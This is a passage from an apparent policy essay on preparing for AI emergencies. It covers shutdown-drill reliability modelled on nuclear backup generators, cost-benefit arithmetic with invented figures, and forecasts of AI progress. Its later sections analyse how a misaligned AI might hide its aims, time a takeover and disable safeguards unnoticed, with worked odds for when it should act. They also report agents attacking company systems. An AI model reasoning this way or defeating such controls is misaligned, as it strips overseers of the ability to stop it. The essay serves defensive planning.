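American nuclear plants have the best long-term records of how standby equipment performs. If a plant loses its connection to the grid, diesel generators must start within seconds to power the safety systems. *Item B-56*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that they started only about 94% of the time in the late 1970s. NRC staff proposed testing every generator at least monthly, and more often after two failures in 20 starts. Owners would have to repair any generator that started less than 90% of the time and then prove that it had improved. The staff estimated that the proposal would cost the industry and the regulator a total of $47 million, offset by about $30 million that the industry would save through lower accident risk.

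The generators are now far more reliable. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) puts the chance that one fails to start at 0.22%, compared with about 6% in the 1970s, though the definition of a failure may have changed. Over 95% of starts are tests, but these seem to be a fair guide to how the generators perform in a real emergency. From 2003 to 2022 there were 597 real starts without a failure, when the test-based rate predicted about one failure.

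Operators start each generator at least 16 times a year. If the failures build up while the engine stands idle, the formula implies that testing only every five years would raise the average chance of a failed start to more than 8%.

In 2022, the chance that a generator would fail to start and run for eight hours was about 2%. Well over half of that came from time when the generator was out of service for the testing or maintenance that keeps it ready.

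Each plant has several generators, and *System Study* (Ma, 2025) estimates how often the whole emergency power system would fail. If four generators were each unavailable 2% of the time and failed independently, all four would be unavailable less than once in a million attempts. For plants that need only one generator out of four or more, the study's average estimate is about one failed start in 4,000. The rate is much higher because backup generators can share design faults, maintenance errors, circuit breakers and other equipment. Similarly, if a company has four ways to shut down a model but all of them depend on one login system, they are likely to fail together more often than their individual failure rates suggest.

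### Shutdown procedures and new AI models

A diesel generator may stay much the same for 30 years, but leading AI developers release new models several times a year. A release can move the service to different chips or another cloud company, give agents new credentials, or retire the older model that hospitals were supposed to fall back on. Any of these changes can break a shutdown procedure that worked the week before.

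Suppose a developer makes one major change a month, and each has a 5% chance of breaking the procedure. Just before the next yearly drill, the chance that the procedure still works is 0.95¹², or about 54%. The developer can do much better by running the drill after every major change, because it would then find a fault soon after the change that caused it. The Iberian blackout inquiry recommended the same approach for black-start plants.

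California's recommendation that companies demonstrate their shutdown controls would be much stronger if it applied to each new model, because a demonstration in January would prove little about a model released in June.

Other parts of a response can go out of date without any change at the developer. A bank that runs the model may reorganize its night staff, and a warning threshold based on last year's models may fail to detect this year's. The government should therefore test its own contacts and triggers even if every company's controls work.

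Staff turnover is harder to fix with a test. Gustafson and Kotowski argue in *Maintenance concepts for Emergency Diesel Generator sets in nuclear power plants* that standby generators need a permanent minimum of knowledgeable engineers. An AI company likewise needs such engineers to maintain the shutdown mechanism for its current model, but its most capable engineers probably prefer to work on the next model.

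### Surprise tests, everyday use and expiry dates

A surprise test is the most realistic remedy because it shows whether the right people answer the phone on an ordinary weekend, but it is disruptive and can go wrong. In January 2018, a worker in Hawaii mistook an unannounced drill for a real attack and sent a false missile warning to phones across the state, which took 38 minutes to correct. Organizers can limit the risk by stopping a drill before the final step, but then they do not learn whether that step works.

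An AI company could run tests that cut off one data center at a time, so that customers barely notice. This would have the same weakness as activating only some of the ships in a class, since staff could get help from the other sites. An occasional test of every site at once would reveal shortages that single-site tests miss.

Everyday use can reveal faults sooner than any drill. If engineers retire old models with the same stop command they would use in an emergency, they will discover a broken command during ordinary work. With weekly use and λ = 0.2, the average chance of failure is 0.2%. The company could also send a small share of its daily traffic to the backup model. But everyday use checks only the parts it involves. Stations had used their alert equipment for years, and many still failed the first national test.

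Frequent tests can also damage equipment. In 1984 the NRC asked nuclear plants to run fewer tests that started a cold diesel engine at full speed, because these tests were wearing out the generators (*Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability*, 1984). The owner of the Fermi plant blamed an engine failure on poor lubrication during such starts, according to an NRC notice. Another NRC report warns that tests burden staff and can disturb a running plant. A company can test a software stop command far more often than a utility can test a diesel engine, because software does not wear out.

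Even without wear, an owner can test too often if each test takes the item out of service. If a test takes d years, the average share of time that the item is unavailable is roughly

λT/2 + d/T

The share of time an item is unavailable is lowest when the interval between tests is T = √(2d/λ), where d is the length of a test and λ is the failure rate. With λ = 0.2 per year and tests that take a day, the best interval is about 60 days, and the item is unavailable 3.3% of the time. Monthly tests would raise that to 4.1%, and yearly tests to nearly 10%.

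Owners can reduce the lost time by keeping one backup working while they repair another. Lundteigen and Rausand compare two ways of repairing a system with two components, either of which can do the job alone. Taking both out of service for a month-long repair causes about 40 times as much repair-related unavailability as taking out only the broken one.

Automatic expiry works best for things that nobody can test by switching on, such as laws, contracts and contact lists. A plan that expires after a year prompts somebody to reread it. Expiry also makes a hidden weakness visible, so people are more likely to fix it. But a busy official may renew a plan without reading it, and a legal power can lapse by accident.

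A better design is to keep the emergency power in force and let the permission for risky activity expire. For example, a company with an overdue shutdown drill would still have to maintain its controls and obey emergency orders, but it could not release another model until it passed the drill. This would give the company a commercial reason to test on time, and a missed deadline would not leave the public without protection.

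## What saved time is worth when the speed of AI progress is uncertain

Tests, spare equipment and standby staff cost money every year, so a government has to decide how much readiness to buy. It can decide this as an insurer would, by estimating how likely an emergency is, how much damage it would do and how much of that the preparation would prevent. The response window W makes this harder, because saving 55 days doesn't help if the emergency is over in an afternoon.

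### The calculation

Call the unprepared response time R0 and the prepared one R1. Preparation changes the outcome only when W is longer than R1 but not longer than R0, so its yearly benefit is

B = p × L × a × P(R1 < W ≤ R0)

Here p is the yearly chance of an emergency, L is the loss if the response fails, and a is the chance that the capacity works when needed. The last term is the probability that W falls in the useful range. The government then subtracts upkeep and the expected harm of false activation.

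All the inputs in this example are invented. As in the earlier example of the escaped agent, R0 is 60 days and R1 is 5 days. The yearly chance of an emergency is 1%, and a failed response costs $10 trillion. The capacity works 60% of the time, which is about the chance that five items, each tested once a year, all work. W is equally likely to take any of five values.

| W | Unprepared government | Prepared government, if its capacity works |
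|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Fails | Fails |
| 7 days | Fails | Succeeds |
| 30 days | Fails | Succeeds |
| 180 days | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 730 days | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Preparation matters in two of the five cases, so the benefit is 0.01 × $10 trillion × 0.6 × 0.4 = $24 billion a year. Cutting R1 to 12 hours would make it matter in the one-day case too and raise the benefit to $36 billion. If W were always a few hours, preparation would be worth nothing at either speed, however large the loss. Every emergency would end in failure, at an expected cost of $100 billion a year. The government would then do better to prevent emergencies, since halving p would save $50 billion a year.

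Nobody can measure p or L for an AI emergency. If the estimate of each could be ten times too high or too low, the $24 billion could be anything from $240 million to $2.4 trillion, which is too wide a range for setting a budget. The formula is more useful for comparing preparations for the same threat, because p and L are then the same for each.

Such a comparison shows how much the preparations depend on one another. In the earlier example, a government with only the standing statute would respond in 40.5 days. None of the five windows lies between 40.5 and 60 days, so the statute alone is worth nothing here. Each of the other four preparations is also worth nothing alone. A government with everything except the statute would respond in 24.5 days, in time for the 30-day window, and would gain $12 billion a year. Adding the statute would then be worth another $12 billion. With a smoother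 range of windows, each preparation would have some value alone, but a finance ministry that judged them one at a time could still reject a package worth buying.

### Subtracting upkeep and false alarms

False activations can cost more than the preparation is worth. In the earlier example of triggers, a mistaken cut-off of a region's data centers cost $500 million. The table uses that figure and an upkeep of $3 billion a year. The strict trigger misses two real emergencies in five, which lowers a from 0.6 to 0.36.

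| Trigger | Benefit | Upkeep | Harm from false activations | Net, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, 5 false activations a year | $14.4 billion | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Sensitive, 100 a year | $24 billion | $3 billion | $50 billion | −$29 billion |
| Sensitive with a 30-minute check, 20 a year | $24 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion | $11 billion |

The sensitive trigger with a check breaks even when p is about 0.54%, or one emergency every 185 years. These calculations include only honest mistakes. Deliberate misuse is much harder to value in money, because its main harm may be a skewed election or a silenced critic rather than lost output.

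### Estimates for pandemics

Economists have done similar calculations for vaccines with much better data. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) starts with how often pandemics happen and how severe they are. The frequencies come from a study of epidemics since 1600, according to the economists' slides, *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (2022). That study found a stable relationship between smaller and larger epidemics, so the many small ones give some information about the rare large ones. The paper then estimates the deaths, lost output and lost human capital (such as missed schooling) for pandemics of different severity.

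The expected losses came to over $700 billion a year, or nearly $18 trillion in present value. Glennerster and colleagues then considered a programme, costing $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards, that would provide enough factories and supplies to vaccinate 70% of the world's population against a new virus within six months. They estimated a net gain of more than $500 billion compared with waiting for a pandemic before investing. The United States would gain over $60 billion even if it acted alone.

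That gain is large compared with the cost but only about 3% of the expected losses, presumably in part because a vaccine would still arrive otherwise, only later.

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated what faster vaccination was worth during the COVID-19 pandemic. They argued that "capacity equals speed", since more factories can produce enough vaccine for the same population sooner. They based their estimate of the pandemic's cost partly on the International Monetary Fund's figures for lost output. According to the paper's 2021 slides, each month of the pandemic killed about 300,000 people and reduced world output by about $500 billion.

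In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), one of the economists reported that capacity for 3 billion courses of vaccine in 2021 was worth about $17.4 trillion, or $5,800 a course. The third billion accounted for $2.4 trillion, or $2,400 a course, so extra capacity becomes less valuable as the total grows. The slides valued further capacity at $600 to $1,000 a course. Buyers were paying $4 to $60, which gave manufacturers little reason to build as much as the world needed. An AI company may have a similarly weak incentive to build a shutdown control, because most of the people it would protect are not its customers.

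The method does not transfer well to AI, because we have no record of AI emergencies comparable to the four-century record of epidemics. Analysts could count small AI incidents and extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has shown a stable relationship between the two, and AI systems change much faster than the conditions in which epidemics spread.

The losses also build up differently. In a pandemic, each month saved is worth something, even if the response is already late. In a loss of control, a response that misses W may achieve nothing. An attack on the power grid is closer to the pandemic case, because each day without power adds to the damage. For harm of that kind the benefit is roughly

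B = p × a × d × (R0 − R1)

where d is the loss per day. With p at 1%, a at 0.6, a loss of $10 billion a day and 55 days saved, it comes to $3.3 billion a year. This formula does not contain W, so preparations against a blackout are easier to justify when nobody knows how fast AI will advance.

### Why value peaks at middling speeds

Faster AI progress probably shortens W. The next table shows how that changes the benefit. Its probabilities are again invented, and p and L stay the same.

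| | Fast progress | Middling progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that W is 1 day | 60% | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that W is 7 days | 20% | 35% | 3% |
| Chance that W is 30 days | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| Chance that W is 180 days | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Chance that W is 730 days | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that the capacity works (a) | 24% | 60% | 60% |
| **Yearly benefit with R1 = 5 days** | **$7 billion** | **$42 billion** | **$8 billion** |
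| **Yearly benefit with R1 = 12 hours** | **$22 billion** | **$48 billion** | **$9 billion** |

Preparation is most valuable when AI progresses at a moderate speed. When progress is slow, an unprepared government usually has time to improvise, and when it is fast, even a five-day response is usually too late.

Fast progress also lowers *a*. If emergency procedures fail because models and software change, tripling the pace of change triples the failure rate. Five items tested once a year would then all work only 24% of the time instead of 61%. Testing every four months would restore the 61%. With *a* at 60%, the benefit under fast progress would be $18 billion instead of $7 billion, which would close almost a third of the gap with middling progress. An AI that deliberately interfered with the preparations would lower *a* further, and more frequent testing might not fix that.

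A faster response is most valuable when AI progress is fast. Cutting R1 from five days to 12 hours triples the benefit if progress is fast but adds only about 14% if it is moderate. A government that expects fast progress should therefore spend more on measures that work within hours, such as cancelling credentials, and less on those that take a week to mobilize.

Faster progress might also make emergencies more likely, which would offset some of the decline. But emergencies would have to be almost six times as likely under fast progress as at middling speeds for the five-day response to be worth the same in both cases.

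### Evidence on how fast AI is progressing

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

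METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a measurement based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The assessment also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

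The report changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts considerably. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By its definition, this is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Its members put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

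Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman researcher might arrive. The median date was February 2027 when they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on Anthropic's data, so they are not independent.

The group had also found a reason to expect a somewhat slower takeoff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added the time developers need to train a new model before they can use an improved method, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One member also worried about delays that the forecast leaves out, so he made the takeoff last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations.

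In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research institute Forethought, Davidson and Houlden model what happens after AI can fully automate AI research. They assume that the supply of chips stays constant and only software improves, and they measure the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace.

| Amount of progress | Chance it happens within one year | Chance it happens within four months |
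|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden say that nobody should trust the exact numbers. They conclude more broadly that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast. They do not expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss what could prevent such rapid progress. For example, some of the best ideas in AI may help only at large scale, so automated researchers with small budgets for experiments might miss them.

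Anthropic's own figures give a more limited picture. It estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents. One copy of Claude studied how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and another graded how automated it was. "Led" means that the AI did most of the task from high-level instructions while a person supervised, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

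The rise since February is striking, though Claude graded its own role. A share of tasks is also a poor measure of speed. If the 26% had taken no time and the rest had gone no faster, the work would have sped up by a factor of only about 1.35. But AI collaborated on most of the remaining work, so the true speedup could be larger.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains,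 according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Some observers still expect slower progress. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) put the median date for almost complete automation of AI research in late 2032, though it came out nine months before METR's study of Anthropic. Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) argued the sceptical case in September. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

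Progress at the leading company has probably accelerated, and Google DeepMind's results suggest that other companies may be behind. The fastest company matters most for emergency planning because it could build the first dangerous system. None of these forecasts gives a value for W, but they make it unwise to plan only for the slow case. They are also a reason against preparations that take years. A government could run a drill within weeks, but a large power transformer ordered today might not arrive until 2029.

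### Keeping options open

*Option value* is the value of being able to decide later, with better information. A government that is unsure about takeoff speed can do the cheap, slow parts of a preparation now and decide on the expensive parts when it knows more.

An example programme needs one year for design and contracts, at a cost of $2 billion, and then one year for construction, at a cost of $48 billion. The government considers only the next six years. It thinks fast, middling and slow progress are equally likely, and after one year it will know which is happening. The yearly benefits are those of the five-day response in the earlier table. The calculations exclude upkeep and interest.

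| Strategy | Expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the whole programme now | $26 billion |
| Do nothing for a year, then start if progress is middling | $25 billion |
| Do the design work now, then build if progress is middling | $38 billion |

The third strategy finishes as early as the first but avoids the construction cost in the two cases where the programme would not pay for itself. Its advantage of $12 billion over committing now is the option value. Draft legislation, supplier contracts and trained staff can serve the same purpose as the design work, because they cost little and take time to arrange.

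The advantage disappears if the government cannot tell which case it is in, so METR's redacted evidence is a practical problem for planners as well as researchers. Forethought notes that AI companies hold the data that could settle the question of a software-driven takeoff, and discusses the case for making it public. If companies instead reported it to governments in confidence, officials could act on it without helping rival developers.

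Waiting is also risky because the emergency might come during the year the government spends learning. That risk is small for a transformer reserve that would take years to build anyway, but large for a contact list that staff could complete this week. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it relies on the crucial events coming later than 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they do. Combining immediate drills with options on slower projects comes closest to avoiding both faults.

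### Preparations that also help after storms

Some preparations would recover part of their cost even without an AI emergency. Spare transformers and extra black-start plants help after hurricanes and ice storms, and that benefit does not depend on how fast AI progresses. A hypothetical package that costs $3 billion a year and has an expected annual benefit of $1.5 billion against AI attacks would lose $1.5 billion a year if that were its only use. If it also prevented $2 billion of storm damage a year, it would have a net annual benefit of $500 million.

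Regular use can also raise a, since it reveals faults sooner. The vaccine programme is a strong example of shared use. Glennerster and colleagues based its expected gain of more than $500 billion on the historical record of epidemics, so the programme would be worthwhile even if nobody ever used AI to make a pathogen.

The sum should include only damage that the preparation would prevent and utilities' existing measures would not. A storm might also use up the spare transformers shortly before an attack. Planners who rely on storm benefits to justify a budget may choose the equipment best suited to storms and place spares on the coast, even when an AI is more likely to attack an inland substation. Orders to shut down a model have few ordinary uses, so their supporters have to justify them mainly by the AI threat.

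### Extinction-sized losses

A loss estimate of $10 trillion is far too low if an AI could kill everyone. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at just $1 million would raise L to $8,000 trillion, 800 times as much. The benefit in the first example would rise from $24 billion to about $19 trillion a year, roughly a sixth of the world's economic output. On this view, almost any preparation would be worth its cost, so the arithmetic about upkeep and false alarms is irrelevant.

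A small chance of extinction can outweigh everything else in the sum, as the objection says. But the formula multiplies averages, and the worst emergencies are unlikely to be average in other respects. An AI able to cause extinction would probably leave a shorter window and be better at defeating countermeasures. Suppose one emergency in 100 threatens extinction. If preparation worked as well in those emergencies as in others, they would add $192 billion a year to the benefit. If a and the chance that W falls in the useful range were each a tenth as high, they would add only $1.9 billion, less than a tenth of the original $24 billion.

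A huge L also increases the expected harm from side effects. If a preparation raised the yearly chance of extinction by one in 100,000, the expected harm would be $80 billion a year. Detonating nuclear weapons in space to disable a rogue AI could plausibly carry a risk of that size because it might provoke retaliation.

A larger L also doesn't help a government choose between preparations against the same extinction threat, because it multiplies all of their benefits equally. With a limited budget, the government still has to compare which preparations would work, how soon they would be ready and how quickly they could take effect in an emergency. For extinction threats, automatic controls and measures that prevent an AI from escaping do better on these criteria, since a response that takes five days would often come too late.

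## Whether a misaligned AI would anticipate the preparations

The figure of 60% for the chance that emergency capacity works treats failures as bad luck, such as a flat battery or an old phone number. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended, might cause the failures on purpose. If it could do so reliably, preparation would still help against accidents and human attackers, but not in the loss-of-control cases that worry planners most. The argument has four steps:

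1. An AI system becomes highly capable and has goals that people would want to stop it from pursuing.
2. It learns about the emergency plans.
3. It recognizes that the plans threaten its goals.
4. It either disables the preparations before it acts, or behaves well until it is so strong that they no longer matter.

The idea that an AI would wait comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people without warning once it is strong enough to win. It would normally wait for a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. If he is right, a drill that goes smoothly with today's models is little evidence of how a stronger model would respond.

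### What the AI would have to want and know

The first step is uncertain. Extra resources and continued operation would be useful for many different goals, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. It also argues that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence. If each of the four steps above had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, there would be only a 24% chance that all four were true.

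Some emergencies involve no hostile goal. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organization Apollo Research, distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they expect to happen occasionally even if researchers learn to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend. A malfunctioning system has no reason to sabotage a shutdown control, so the argument doesn't count against preparing for malfunctions.

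The second step is much better supported. Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which probably includes bills, technical standards and reports on crisis exercises. An agent working inside an AI company may also be able to read internal procedures.

But a system can know about a plan without taking it into account. A 2026 forum post, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, distinguishes between a model's ability to explain consequences and the weight it gives them when it acts. A model may know in the abstract how security teams respond to an incident, but largely ignore this after working for a long time to get past an obstacle. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face set off alerts in both June and July, so they were apparently not planning carefully around the company's defences.

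### Models that reason about their own training

Some evidence suggests that models can look further ahead. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), Højmark and Newman describe transcripts of standard tests that they read for Apollo Research. GLM-5.3 is a later version of the model Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in. In some transcripts, it reasoned that developers might train on its answers, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future models. It took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

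A misaligned model would need the same kind of reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals unchanged, and pursue them later, so GLM-5.3's reasoning makes Bostrom's patient AI somewhat more plausible. But GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally, and it seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman suspect that this developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during training. Their finding is about training and is not evidence that the model would look for emergency plans or try to defeat them.

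It can be hard to tell what a model believes about its situation. In some scenarios, OpenAI found a model's reasoning about tests and rewards so elaborate that its researchers struggled to say whether the model thought it was in training. OpenAI also describes how a model can correctly recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. A model that misreads its situation in this way might also misjudge when it is strong enough to act.

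Other evidence is mildly reassuring. In July 2026 the newsletter *AI Radar #34* summarized an Anthropic report on cases in which models took inappropriate actions on their own initiative. The cases were less severe than those in the previous year's report, none involved blackmail, and in some it was unclear whether the model had made the wrong choice. A patient misaligned AI would also behave well in tests, so this improvement cannot rule one out. But good behaviour cannot count as evidence of a hidden plan either, because then no test result could count against the theory that such a plan exists.

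### The risks of waiting

Waiting is dangerous for an AI that has rivals. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, imagines two systems that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to act first. Each therefore has a reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In one of his scenarios, many systems attack despite poor odds because they expect their odds to get worse. Some might want only enough independence to survive a stronger AI, rather than to take over the world.

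People can also discover a misaligned system or replace it with a newer model. To illustrate the effect of these risks, suppose an AI would have a 20% chance of succeeding if it acted now and a 60% chance if it acted in a year.

| Monthly risk of discovery or replacement | Chance that it lasts the year | Chance of success if it waits | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 53% | Wait |
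| 5% | 54% | 32% | Wait |
| 10% | 28% | 17% | Act now |

Leading developers release several models a year, so a monthly risk of 10% is plausible. But Bostrom noted that an AI might accept its own replacement if it expected its successor to pursue similar goals. In that case, only the risk of discovery would put it under pressure. The example also assumes that the AI cares only about its chance of success, not about what happens if it fails.

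Weaker systems may misjudge the preparations. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) argues that theorists focus on a nearly flawless superintelligence and neglect the faulty systems likely to come before it, some of which would act too soon and so give people a warning. He stresses that this is speculation about technology that does not exist yet. One objection is that AI systems might learn to hide their aims and judge their chances before they are able to win, in which case the first serious attempt would probably succeed. But models are often excellent at one task and poor at another, so there is little reason to expect every system to learn these skills in that order.

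Shutdown controls and isolation plans have a good chance of working against a premature takeover attempt. Even so, Sotala warns that an AI too weak to take over the world might cause hundreds of millions of deaths while trying.

Announcing new defences can also lead an AI to act sooner. In the row with a 5% monthly risk, suppose a government announces safeguards that will halve the AI's later chance of success, from 60% to 30%. Waiting would then give the AI a 16% chance overall, compared with 20% if it acted before the safeguards were ready. The announcement would lower the AI's chance of winning from 32% to 20%, but bring the emergency forward by a year. A government should therefore have basic defences working before it announces better ones.

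### Tampering and the five safeguards

The AI could instead disable the preparations first, but people may notice, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked the company's own systems on 19 July. Tampering is a useful warning only if somebody recognizes it as tampering, though. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had treated the agents' takeover of an internal service mainly as a software fault.

Ordinary breakdowns make sabotage harder to recognize. If a company has five safeguards and each fails once every five years on average, it will have about one innocent failure a year. Fifty such companies would have about 50 a year, and investigators would soon expect a harmless explanation. Good maintenance keeps safeguards working and also makes sabotage easier to notice, because a failure is more suspicious when failures are rare.

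The number of safeguards matters less than whether they fail independently. Suppose a company has five safeguards, any one of which could stop the AI, and the AI has a 0.72 probability of disabling each one unnoticed. If the safeguards are independent, the probability that it disables all five unnoticed is 0.72⁵, or about 0.19. If they all share one control system, the AI only has to defeat that system, and the probability is 0.72.

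| Arrangement | Probability that the AI succeeds unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Five independent safeguards, any one of which is enough | 0.19 |
| Four on one control system and one separate, any one of which is enough | 0.52 |
| Five on one control system | 0.72 |
| Five independent parts that must all work | At least 0.72 |

The last row describes many real plans, including the five-item response in the earlier readiness example. The AI can target the weakest part, and each extra part of this kind gives it another target.

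Moving one safeguard off the shared system lowers the probability from 0.72 to 0.52 and would probably cost much less than separating all five. Improving each safeguard also helps a great deal. If the AI had a 0.5 chance against each of five independent safeguards, its chance against all of them would be about 0.03. If its chance against each stayed at 0.72, the company would need ten independent safeguards to get below 0.05.

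It is hard to make safeguards truly independent, as the shared faults of nuclear plants' backup generators showed. If several safeguards rely on the same AI model to detect trouble, one blind spot could defeat them all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about societies, whose institutions may fail together if they depend on shared models or infrastructure.

### Extremely costly and impossible cases

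Gruetzemacher's division between cases in which regaining control is extremely costly and those in which it is impossible also determines which preparations are useful. People need a response plan for the extremely costly cases, but the only useful preparation for the impossible ones is to change conditions beforehand so that fewer arise.

His response plan has three levels. The lowest is limited to actions within a single data center. The middle level restricts networks, computing or robots more widely, and the highest shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could harm billions of people. He would use a level only when the incident is about as damaging as the response itself would be.

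People should also keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. Otherwise, an AI that survived the shutdown could start again as soon as they lifted the restrictions. But a government under pressure to restore power may be less able to wait than the AI.

Stix and colleagues similarly distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty, from "strict" loss of control, which means human extinction. Gruetzemacher's impossible cases also include futures in which people survive but never regain control.

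To reduce the number of impossible cases, Gruetzemacher relies on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. Besides the power-plant shutdown switches, he suggests requiring two people to prove their identity in person before a plant can restart. He also suggests that robots should stop unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorization from equipment under human control. An AI would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people to help it.

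This approach is promising because its designers do not have to predict the AI's plan, though they must find every important weakness. Gruetzemacher calls for an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep it possible to regain control, and admits that it is unclear who could manage such a project. The AI could also still deceive the people who hold the keys, which physical locks cannot prevent.

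### Measures that work even if the AI knows about them

A preparation is more dependable if the AI gains little by reading about it. The table applies this test to several measures.

| Measure | What changes if the AI knows about it |
|---|---|
| Manual switches | Little, because a person has to operate them on the spot |
| Printed plans | It may know what they say but cannot alter the paper copies remotely |
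| Equipment of several different designs | It still has to defeat each design separately |
| Controls that disconnect the system when they fail | Disabling the control causes the disconnection it was trying to avoid |
| Undisclosed monitoring | It may behave well wherever it expects people to be watching |
| Surprise inspections | They lose much of their value if it learns the date |
| AI tools designed to fight a rogue AI | It can prepare for them in advance |

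The first four should form the core of a plan, and the others can add some uncertainty for the AI.

Controls that disconnect by default guard against the AI but can harm its users. Gruetzemacher recommends that a compromised circuit-breaker leave systems disconnected. If 100 data centers each had such a control, and each control failed once every five years, there would be about 20 unnecessary disconnections a year. An attacker could also break the controls to cause an outage, so essential services would still need backups.

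### Secrecy against an AI adversary

Governments could try to hide their plans from AI systems, much as the United States hides its Presidential Emergency Action Documents from foreign enemies. This would be difficult, because officials and engineers increasingly use AI to write, search and summarize documents. To keep a plan secret, governments would have to store it on paper or isolated computers and check it without outside AI tools.

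Secrecy also makes testing harder. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of disabling a control it knows about and a 25% chance if the control is secret. The owner tests the known control every month but the secret one only every five years, to avoid revealing it. At the failure rate used earlier for standby items, the known control works about 50% of the time against the AI and the secret one about 47%, so the less frequent testing more than offsets the benefit of secrecy. In an accident with no adversary, the known control works 99% of the time and the secret one only 63%.

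Publishing the results of exercises involves a similar trade-off. Smith and colleagues openly described the gaps in US planning that RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents revealed, and an AI could read their report. But without the report, Congress and the companies involved might not have known they needed to fix those gaps, and an AI able to exploit them could probably have guessed they existed anyway.

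Deterrence is another reason for openness, since a hidden defence cannot discourage anyone. Gruetzemacher argues that strong, well-known preparations would make an AI less certain that a takeover would succeed. The threat has to be credible, so he also wants countries to be able to survive their own emergency measures.

Nobody has shown that this kind of deterrence works on an AI. It cannot prevent accidents, and Gruetzemacher recognizes that a system that expects developers to replace it soon may have little to lose. Deterrence might also just persuade an AI to wait longer, though that could still be valuable if people used the time to find and correct its misalignment.

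The public should also be told the main outlines of the preparations. People who may lose electricity, communications or medical software in a shutdown should be able to debate the rules beforehand. They are also more likely to cooperate with measures they have heard of.

Cryptographers hold that a cipher should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Governments could likewise publish the legal powers, the kinds of control and the results of drills, and keep secret the passwords, the identification codes and the dates of surprise tests. They could also delay publishing a specific weakness until somebody has repaired it.

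### If the AI is vastly superior

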